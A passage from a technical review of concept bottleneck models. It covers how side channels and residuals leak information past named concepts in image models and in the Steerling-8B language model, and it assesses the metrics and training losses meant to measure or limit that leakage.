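Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer for photograph $x$ after full correction, $f$ is the label predictor and $\mathcal L_y$ is the usual task loss. The total training loss adds $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ times this term to the usual training loss. Each training step needs one extra pass through the label predictor, which made training a concept embedding model about 10 percent slower.

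The paper proves that this loss leads to sufficiency. Assume that a fully corrected layer consists of the true concepts $C$ and the residual $R$, and that the label predictor is flexible enough to make the best use of them. The lowest average loss it can reach is then

$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C)$$

Training can't change $H(Y \mid C)$, which is a property of the data, so it can lower the loss further only by raising $I(Y; R \mid C)$, the information about the answer that the residual adds.

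The proof doesn't cover localization. In the example with four species, the colour residual and the species residual both leave no uncertainty about the answer, so both bring the loss to zero. A model that needs the crest and one that ignores it can therefore have the same loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that the loss doesn't guarantee localization, but suggests that it might appear anyway because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. During a corrected pass, the model is given the true crest value, so the encoder only has to identify the colour. Learning to recognise the crest again and store it somewhere else would be a more complex solution.

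One experiment supports this. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network, picked 22 units in its second-to-last layer and overwrote them with the true concept values when calculating $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$. After training, correcting those units improved the network's accuracy. Although there was no concept loss, the units also learned to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8 percent. That is well above chance but far below the roughly 94 percent for models trained on the concepts, so a model can respond to corrections while predicting its concepts rather poorly.

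Training may be less likely to reach the simple solution when a network can memorise its training photographs, because a side channel that recognises each photograph makes the loss small without the concepts. SUN has 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, so Espinosa Zarlenga also trained versions on it with 75 percent of the side channel's units switched off at random.

### The 22-concept experiment

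The main comparison is between two models described earlier, a wide one with 500 unnamed numbers beside its 22 concept scores (73.3 percent accuracy) and a narrow one with only the scores (47.6 percent). Espinosa Zarlenga trained the wide model with $\lambda_{\text{int}} = 5$ and used the independently trained narrow model as the low-leakage baseline. Both models have linear label predictors and recognised the concepts about equally well, with AUCs of 93.7 and 93.9 percent.

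Corrections also made the wide model much more accurate. After several, it was more accurate than the narrow model was with all its concepts corrected. A wide model trained without the extra loss did not improve with corrections, so the number of unnamed values can't explain the difference.

Espinosa Zarlenga then compared how the models weight their inputs by listing, for each species, the five inputs with the largest weights in each label predictor and counting how many appear on both lists.

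| Compared with the narrow model | Average overlap out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Another narrow model from a different training run | 4.45 |
| Wide model with the extra loss | 4.31 |
| Wide model without the extra loss | 2.01 |

The wide model has 522 inputs, so five chosen at random would have an average overlap of only about 0.05 with the narrow model's list. An overlap of 4.31 means the wide model's largest weights are nearly always on concepts, and mostly on the same ones as the narrow model's. The pattern also held for longer lists. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that the wide model should count as interpretable if the narrow one does.

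The extra loss also made other leaky designs respond to corrections, often without reducing their accuracy on species or concepts. Results were similar on CIFAR-10, on all 312 CUB attributes and on AwA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts. On AwA2, jointly trained scalar models with the extra loss started out more accurate than independently trained ones, but lost accuracy as corrections overwrote the leaked information.

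### How much of the answer responds

The experiment shows that concepts can influence a wide model's answers, but it doesn't show that they account for most of the prediction. Suppose the label predictor's score for the right species minus its score for the closest rival is the sum of a concept part, which can range from −2 to 2, and a side-channel part. The side-channel part is 10 in 70 of 100 photographs, −1 in 20, and −10 in the other 10.

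The model is right 70 percent of the time if the predicted concepts contribute nothing on balance, and 90 percent of the time if the corrected concepts contribute 2. The accuracy curve rises by 20 percentage points, even though no change to the concepts could have altered the answer in 80 of the 100 photographs.

The list of largest weights has a similar limitation because it leaves out the other 517 weights for each species. Five concepts with weights of 2 and scores between 0 and 1 can add at most 10 to a species' score, while 500 side-channel numbers with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 add 50. The side-channel numbers also have no fixed range, so one with a small weight can still change the score a lot if its value is large. A better comparison would multiply each weight by how much its input varies between photographs.

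The wide model's accuracy was 25.7 points higher than the narrow model's, so it alone was right on at least 25.7% of the photographs. The two models recognise the concepts about equally well and give most weight to the same ones, so most of these extra correct answers probably come from the 500 unnamed numbers in the side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that a narrow model explains no more while making many more mistakes. That is a reasonable case for using the wide model, but a user who sees only the 22 scores cannot tell which answers those scores explain.

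Kalampalikis and colleagues directly estimated what share of a model's predictive ability comes from the concepts rather than the side channel. On a version of FashionMNIST with a complete concept set, corrections improved every model they compared, but the improvement was larger in models where the concepts' share was higher. The steepness of a curve can therefore help to compare similar models on the same data, but a rising curve alone does little to show how large the share is.

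Corrections also have an unusually large effect on CUB, because its concepts are labeled per species and the true concepts therefore partly reveal the species. If accuracy on CUB rises as concepts are corrected, the label predictor may have learned each species' concept profile, yet still rely mainly on other information when no concepts are corrected.

### When noise spoils the leaked information

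Leaked information that survives a correction can also do harm. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied test images that differ from the training images, for example because of noise. A birdwatcher can often still see the crest in a noisy photograph and correct the model. But the model computes the vectors for "present" and "absent" from the same photograph, so they may be unlike any the label predictor received in training. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

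One proposed minimum standard for corrections compares the model with a predictor that doesn't use the image. After a user supplies the true values of some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those values. A small network trained on true concepts, with some hidden at random, provides an estimate of that predictor's accuracy.

The table shows accuracy in percent before and after full correction. The noisy images have up to 10 percent of their colour values set fully on or off. The residual model adds a side channel to its concept scores. The fixed-vector model uses several numbers per concept, but a correction inserts the same learned vector for every photograph.

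| Dataset | Model | Clean, none corrected | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Scalar | 71.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| CUB | Residual | 71.8 | 88.1 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scalar | 77.0 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Concept embedding | 80.1 | 90.6 | 75.3 |
| CelebA | Fixed vectors | 31.7 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

Comparing clean and noisy photographs after full correction is a stronger test of dependence than an ordinary curve. A clean photograph and its noisy copy then have exactly the same concept values, so any difference between the model's answers must come from other information. On CIFAR-10, the concept embedding model's accuracy differs by 15 points between clean and noisy images, so noise changed its answer on at least 15 percent of the images even though every concept was correct. For the residual model on CUB, noise changed the answer on at least 38 percent.

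The scalar models show no difference because a correction replaces everything their label predictors receive. The fixed-vector model also shows no difference, even though it uses 32 numbers per concept. Poisoning therefore comes from information that still varies with the photograph after a correction, regardless of the number of dimensions.

The residual model also shows why a steep curve can mislead. With noisy images, its accuracy rose from 4 to 50 percent as the researchers corrected its concepts, a gain of 46 points. With clean images, it gained only 16 points. Noise had made its initial accuracy very low, which left more room for improvement, but the model still ended up far less accurate than the scalar one.

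### Turning leakage down when the model is unsure

The researchers' remedy is a model called MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model. Each concept has a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector, and the model adds a residual from the photograph to each:

$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar c_i^{\pm} + \big(1 - H(\hat p_i)\big)\, r_i^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $\bar c_i^{\pm}$ are the fixed vectors, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ are the residuals and $H(\hat p_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted concept score in bits. The model keeps about 71 percent of the residual when the score is 0.95, 28 percent when it is 0.8 and none when it is 0.5. Noise tends to make concept scores less certain, so the model should rely less on an unusual photograph.

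Training also includes a loss on the model's answers from the true concepts and the fixed vectors, with every residual removed. This loss is stricter than $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, which leaves the residuals in place. In the four-species example, a residual that encodes the species would satisfy $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ by itself, but it can't lower this loss, so the label predictor has to learn to use the crest. MixCEM also switches off some residuals at random during training, which prepares the label predictor to work without them.

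On clean photographs with the 22 CUB concepts, MixCEM identified 74.5 percent of the birds, about the same as a concept embedding model (74.4) and far more than a jointly trained scalar model (56.5). But when images were reduced to a quarter of their size and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than two kinds of concept embedding model. Among the models designed for incomplete concept sets, it was the only one that usually met the minimum standard on noisy images, though it fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA.

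On CelebA, some leakage remained even with every concept corrected. MixCEM reached 69.2 percent accuracy on clean images and 62.5 percent on noisy ones, while the fixed-vector model reached 63.0 percent on both. The residuals thus seem to add about six points on clean images and do almost no harm on noisy ones. But the gap between clean and noisy images also means that at least 6 or 7 percent of MixCEM's answers still depended on something other than the corrected concepts.

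The protection depends on the concept scores becoming uncertain when an image is unfamiliar. If a bird appears clearly against an unfamiliar background, their uncertainty may stay low, and the model will keep most of the residual, including anything it learned about backgrounds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested such a change with the switched bird backgrounds that Koh and colleagues introduced. They found that, with the complete concept list and no corrections, MixCEM was less accurate than the fixed-vector model, and they suggest that fixed vectors help here by blocking information unrelated to the concepts. Corrections can't help when an image is too degraded for a person to recognise the concepts, and MixCEM may not block all the harmful leakage in that case.

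## What side channels and residuals do to concept dependence

MixCEM's residuals and the 500 unnamed numbers in Espinosa Zarlenga's wide model are versions of the same compromise: the named concepts stay readable, and a second route carries the other information needed to predict the label. That route only has to carry how grey the bird is for the label predictor to separate the cardinal from the pyrrhuloxia. But ordinary training doesn't prevent it from carrying the species itself, and then the label predictor can predict the label without using the concepts.

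Correcting a model's concept predictions shows whether concepts can change an answer, but not how many answers the side channel determines alone. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures this by turning the side channel off.

### Turning the side channel off

Write $c$ for the concepts and $z$ for the side channel. Debot and Marra describe a wide range of designs with one formula:

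$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z)$$

Turning the side channel off means replacing $p(z \mid x)$, which depends on the photograph, with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every photograph. The label predictor still receives an input of the expected size, but that input doesn't help it tell one bird from another. The fixed input can be the side channel's average value over the training photographs, or the model can learn it.

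The sidechannel independence score is the share of inputs for which the model gives the same answer in both modes:

$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_x = \bar y_x\,\big]$$

Here $y_x$ is the ordinary answer and $\bar y_x$ is the answer with the side channel off. If the answer stays the same for 70 of 100 photographs, the score is 70 percent. A higher score means the model relies less on the side channel.

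The definition also covers concept embedding models, because Debot and Marra treat the "present" and "absent" vectors as the side channel. Turning the side channel off gives every photograph the same two vectors for each concept, so the sixteen numbers in a concept's mixed vector carry no more information than the score used to mix them. They also round the scores to yes or no and don't train them on the task loss, which limits how much unnamed information the scores can carry.

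A model can score high without using its concepts. Suppose a model predicts whether a face is young from the side channel alone, and predicts yes for 90 of 100 faces. With the side channel fixed at a typical value, it predicts yes for all 100. The score is 90 percent, although no concept affects any prediction. The score is therefore more informative alongside the model's accuracy with the side channel off.

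A low score can also exaggerate reliance, because an average vector may be unlike anything the label predictor received in training. Debot and Marra used averages for models trained without their penalty and learned values for models trained with it. This may account for part of the difference between the two groups.

### Penalising reliance

The penalty makes the two modes agree during training:

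$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \cdot \text{concept loss} + \beta \cdot D\big(p(y \mid x),\, \bar p(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the prediction with the side channel off and $D$ measures the distance between the two predictions. Unlike Espinosa Zarlenga's loss on corrected concepts, this term penalises a side channel that encodes the species whenever the concepts alone would give a different prediction.

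Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. In CelebA, the task is to predict whether a face is male, young and attractive. The other labelled attributes serve as concepts, but they don't fully determine the answers. In MNIST-Addition, the task is to predict the sum of two handwritten digits. The concepts are the digits, so they fully determine the answer.

Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their side channels, even on MNIST-Addition, where a neural label predictor could have computed the sum from the concepts. With the penalty, designs with a neural label predictor stayed accurate on that task, and their predictions were almost the same with the side channel off. On CelebA, more independence from the side channel generally meant lower accuracy, and $\beta$ controlled this trade-off.

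The penalty can have little effect on accuracy. A model with a linear label predictor reached 84.75 percent accuracy on CelebA with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it. For the label "young", the penalty also moved the largest weights from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Weights alone are weak evidence of concept dependence, but here they are consistent with the independence score.

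Two existing methods for encouraging concept use increased independence less than the penalty did. One randomly switches off the whole side channel during training. The other trains a concept-only predictor to be as accurate as possible and adds the side channel's contribution to its output. The penalty also made answers respond more to corrected concepts, as expected if the answers depend less on anything else.

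### When the label predictor is too simple

A model may need its side channel even when the concept list is complete. In the exclusive-or task, a linear label predictor can't compute the answer from two concept scores. But the side channel can hold one number for "first concept only" and another for "second concept only", and the label predictor can add them. The concepts then fully determine what the side channel contains, yet the model fails without it.

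The same problem appeared on MNIST-Addition. Designs with a linear label predictor, or one limited to equally simple rules, were either accurate but completely reliant on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A more expressive label predictor removes the need for the side channel but is harder to read. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish between whether a prediction uses only named concepts and whether a person can follow the calculation, and improving one can worsen the other.

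Logic rules can sometimes provide both accuracy and independence. One design learns a list of rules and uses the side channel to pick which one to apply. It did badly on MNIST-Addition at first, although enough rules can express any sum. With rules from a decision tree, its accuracy and independence were both nearly perfect.

These cases also show why the information in a side channel is a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Havasi and colleagues proposed a completeness score, which compares how well a model predicts when its side channel comes from the concepts and when it comes from the image. Debot and Marra describe a linear label predictor that gives every concept a weight of zero and uses only the side channel. Its completeness score is still perfect if the concepts determine the answer.

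Forcing the side channel to be statistically independent of the concepts doesn't solve the problem either. The side channel could still determine many predictions using information that the concepts lack. When the concepts are complete but the label predictor is too simple, the model would also lose the combinations of concepts it needs.

### Letting a correction reach the residual

In most designs with a side channel, correcting a concept leaves the side channel unchanged. If the model fails to detect a cardinal's crest, its side channel may also contain evidence for a tanager, and that evidence remains after a birdwatcher corrects the crest concept. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the correction also updates the side channel.

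For each photograph, their model predicts a joint bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution over the logits of the concepts and of the residual variables. The distribution includes covariances, which describe how the variables tend to move together. When a person corrects a concept, the model recalculates what it expects of the others. For one concept $c$ and one residual variable $r$, the residual's new mean is

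$$\mu_r + \frac{\Sigma_{rc}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\big(z_c^{\text{new}} - \mu_c\big)$$

where $\mu_r$ and $\mu_c$ are the original means, $\Sigma_{rc}$ is the covariance, $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the concept's variance and $z_c^{\text{new}}$ is the corrected logit.

Suppose the crest has a score of 0.2 (a logit of −1.39) and the correction raises it to 0.95 (a logit of 2.94). With a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the residual's mean rises by $0.5 \times 4.33$, or about 2.17. If it started at −1, it ends at 1.17, and the corresponding probability rises from 27 to 76 percent. With a covariance of zero, the residual wouldn't change.

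The model then samples a zero or one for every concept and residual variable and passes these values to a linear label predictor. Training includes Espinosa Zarlenga's loss on corrected concepts, calculated after the residual has changed.

The table shows accuracy in percent before any corrections, with 20 residual variables. The columns give the number of concepts, and the last row is a linear classifier given the true concepts.

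| Model | CUB, 112 | CUB, 22 | AwA2, 85 | AwA2, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| Stochastic, no residual | 71.3 | 49.0 | 91.9 | 68.4 |
| Concept embedding | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic, without the extra loss | 70.9 | 64.4 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic, with the extra loss | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| No concepts | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
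| True concepts | 100.0 | 84.9 | 100.0 | 76.2 |

The residual makes little difference when the concept list is complete. With only nine AwA2 concepts, it adds 23 points, although the AUC for recognising the concepts is 99.1 percent with or without it. Most of that gain must therefore come from the 20 unnamed variables.

Corrections still had a large effect. On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting all of them raised accuracy above 90 percent, while a linear classifier given the true concepts alone reaches 84.9 percent. Both the corrected concepts and the residual therefore contributed to the predictions.

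The extra loss seems to matter more than the link between concepts and residuals. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual to 500 variables and trained without the loss, correcting concepts barely changed accuracy, even though each correction could update the residual. With the loss, models with 20 and 500 residual variables responded to corrections about equally well. The main comparisons vary the loss and the size of the residual but always keep the joint distribution, so they don't isolate the benefit of updating the residual.

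Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a concept may leave a residual variable almost unchanged, even if the two rise and fall together from one photograph to the next. This can happen when their predicted means vary together but their covariance within each photograph is close to zero.

Even when the update works and the answer responds more consistently to a correction, the correction's effect is harder to interpret. Part of the change in the answer passes through unnamed variables, so the displayed concepts explain less of it, and the crest's own weight no longer predicts how much correcting the crest will affect the answer.

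### Steerling-8B

Nobody can list every concept that appears in general text, so a language model restricted to named concepts would lose a lot of information. Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, therefore has named concepts and two other routes for information they don't capture. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It generates text by filling in hidden tokens in blocks of 64.

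An automated system divided the training text into short passages and labelled each one using a library of 33,732 concepts, such as "academic and commercial publishing". The model also learns 101,196 features without predefined names, which Madsen and colleagues call unknown concepts. In the terms used for image models, these features are part of the side channel.

Before predicting a token, an ordinary language model has an internal state $h$, which in this case is a list of 4,096 numbers. Steerling-8B writes its final state as a sum:

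$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. Each unnamed feature has an activation $u_j$ and a vector $U_j$. The residual is what remains, $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$. In the finished model, at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed features contribute to each prediction.

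The last step is linear, so the score for each possible token $y$ splits exactly into three parts:

$$\ell_y = a_y + b_y + r_y$$

Here $a_y$ comes from the named concepts, $b_y$ from the unnamed features and $r_y$ from the residual. Each is the dot product of the matching vector and the token's output weights, $W_y$, so $a_y = \hat k^\top W_y$. In turn, $a_y$ is the sum of one contribution per named concept. These contributions are exact, whereas gradients describe only tiny changes.

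### An exact sum with any set of names

The exactness comes from the definition of the residual. Substituting $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ into the sum gives $\bar h = h$, as Madsen and colleagues also point out, so the output layer receives the original state. Replacing all the concept vectors with random ones would change the residual to make up the difference, so the prediction would stay the same and the new contributions would still add up exactly.

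Removing a concept has an effect only if the residual stays fixed, because recalculating the residual would return the score to its original value. With the residual fixed, setting $k_i$ to zero lowers the score for token $y$ by exactly $k_i K_i^\top W_y$. Holding the residual fixed is sensible, and the result is a real causal effect of removing the vector, but it doesn't show whether that vector corresponds to the concept's name.

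Madsen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "sports" variable that also encodes gender. Its calculated contribution still correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but its label is incomplete. This is the same leakage that affects image models, and an exact sum doesn't rule it out.

Any dependence on the named concepts must therefore come from training. The concept loss trains the activations to match the labels, and the true labels replace the predicted activations for part of training. Another loss trains the unnamed features to reproduce what the named concepts leave out. Dropout of the residual, at a rate of 10 percent and later 30 percent, discourages the model from relying on it.

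### How well it recognises named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure concept recognition by the concept loss on new text, which is 0.002. This loss is small mainly because almost every concept is absent from any one passage. In a test of the labelling system, passages received about eight concepts each. A model that ignored the text and assigned each of the 33,732 concepts a probability of about 0.00024 (eight divided by 33,732) would also have a loss of roughly 0.002. The low loss is therefore very little evidence of high concept recall. The 96.8 percent recall reported in the paper is for a search index that retrieves training passages.

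Another measure uses an AI judge to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the names of sampled concepts match the tokens their vectors promote most. Steerling-8B scored 3.77 before instruction tuning, so the vectors usually promote fitting words. This is evidence of how the vectors affect the output, but it doesn't show that the concepts become active in the right passages.

One experiment suggests that the model's performance doesn't depend on these matches. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models under two schedules. One kept replacing predicted concepts with true labels half of the time, and the other gradually stopped doing so. The match between names and tokens reached about 3.7 under the first schedule and stalled near 2.6 under the second, but the models did equally well on every test of language ability. The names evidently fit the activations less well when the language loss can shape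 the activations freely.

### What the share through concepts counts

The figure that seems closest to concept dependence is concept contribution, the share of each token's score that comes through the concept module:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |r_y|}$$

It was 85.1 percent after the main training run, 87.6 percent after a shorter second stage and 89.3 percent after instruction tuning.

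The unnamed features count towards this share. If named concepts contribute 2 to a token's score, unnamed features 5 and the residual 1, the share is 87.5 percent, although named concepts account for only 25 percent of the score. Swapping the 2 and the 5 raises the named concepts' part to 62.5 percent and leaves the share unchanged. A reported share of 87.6 percent is therefore compatible with almost any degree of dependence on named concepts.

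The absolute values also hide cancellation. If named concepts contribute 5, unnamed features −5 and the residual 1, the first two cancel and the total equals the residual, but the share is still 91 percent. The Madsen formula would give the same share if the unnamed features contributed 5 and reinforced the concepts.

To save memory, Steerling-8B confines the sum of its unnamed features (the side channel) to 256 directions, however many features there are. In an experiment with a smaller model, removing this restriction raised the apparent share of concepts from about 80 to 90 percent. The match between concept names and tokens stayed the same.

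Madsen and colleagues also trained models of different sizes to see how the measures change with computing power. As computing power increased, the share and the match between names and tokens rose on average, while the named and unnamed parts became less correlated. These trends are encouraging because one might expect larger models to bypass the concepts more. But computing power explained only about half of the variation in the share among Steerling-type models, and a rising share could come entirely from the unnamed features.

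The measures didn't always improve together during training. After instruction tuning, the share rose again, but the loss that measures linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts also rose, from 1.5 to 2.9. More overlap makes it harder to attribute a prediction to one part or the other.

A more informative measure would count only the named concepts. The test that Debot and Marra use would be better still. It would replace the unnamed features and the residual with values that don't depend on the text, then count how often the predicted token stays the same.

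### Removing the residual

Madsen and colleagues also trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters without the residual. Its final state was $\hat k + \hat u$, so the share was 100 percent by construction. But from the start of training, it predicted text less well than the model with a residual, and it never caught up. On HellaSwag, a commonsense test of picking the most plausible continuation from four options, its accuracy stalled near 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the model with a residual. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated almost half of the model's advantage over chance.

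Madsen and colleagues conclude that the perfect share isn't a sign of a better decomposition, and they kept the residual. They are right, and the same reasoning limits what a share of 88 percent can show. A model without a residual can still bypass the named concepts through the unnamed features, which training encourages to carry everything the named concepts don't. It could therefore have a share of 100 percent while its named concepts contributed almost nothing.

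The experiment shows that the residual carried useful information, but it is less clear how much a model must lose without one, because this model also confined its unnamed features to 256 of the state's 2,304 directions. With fewer restrictions, those features might have replaced more of what the residual carried.

Steerling-8B's general performance is also no evidence that its predictions depend on the named concepts, because the output layer receives the full original state. The model averaged 51.6 percent across seven tests, while six open models of similar size, trained with at least twice as much computing power, averaged about 58 percent. This is a good result for a model trained with these extra losses.

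### Steering with a concept

Steering, which adds a concept's vector to the model's internal state while it writes, gives better evidence that the concept vectors can influence the output. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts this way on the model from the main training run. An AI judge rated how strongly the text expressed the concept and how well it read, each from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept in the text | Quality |
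|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Adding the vector made the text express the concept slightly more strongly than naming the concept in the prompt did, but the text was much worse. For roughly a third of the concepts, the model's own activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers steered it, a problem they associate with rarer concepts. After they trained the model to respond to steering, steering scored 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

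Steering resembles intervening on an image model and can prove only as much. In the steering experiments, a strong enough push along a concept's vector changed the text, but this doesn't mean that the concept normally determines what the model writes. The push also acts on the internal state before the model splits it into parts, including a residual that preserves whatever the concepts and features miss. The push can therefore reach the output through the residual even when the named concept never becomes active.

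### Concept layers for language models in 2025

In December 2025, Guide Labs described an earlier version of the design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025). They placed a concept layer between a standard language model and its output layer and trained the whole system from scratch. This version had no residual, so the output layer received only $\hat k + \hat u$. They therefore wrote that "every prediction must go through concepts", but that is true only if "concepts" includes the unnamed features, which they trained to match the rest of the state.

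In their 2025 results, Ismail and colleagues reported the AUC for detecting named concepts, a more informative measure of recognition than the later concept loss. The AUC stayed about the same as the models grew. Probes trained on the concept representation also detected concepts better than probes trained on the remaining part. Neither result shows that the model uses this information.

The accuracy results are harder to reconcile with the 2026 ablation. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues found that models with and without the concept layer had nearly the same average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag, at each of three sizes. In the 2026 ablation, a model without a residual performed much worse. The two comparisons used different baselines, an ordinary language model in 2025 and a concept model with a residual in 2026. Restricting the unnamed features to 256 directions may also have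 contributed to the 2026 loss.

Other work in 2025 avoided the problem by using narrower tasks. Madsen and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (not the group that studied hard concepts), who used categories such as world, sport, business and technology for a dataset of news articles. Those categories are also the dataset's classes, so a short list of concepts can be enough to predict the class without a side channel. A model that must continue any text has no comparable list. Even Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts missed useful information, which its designers chose to pass through a residual.
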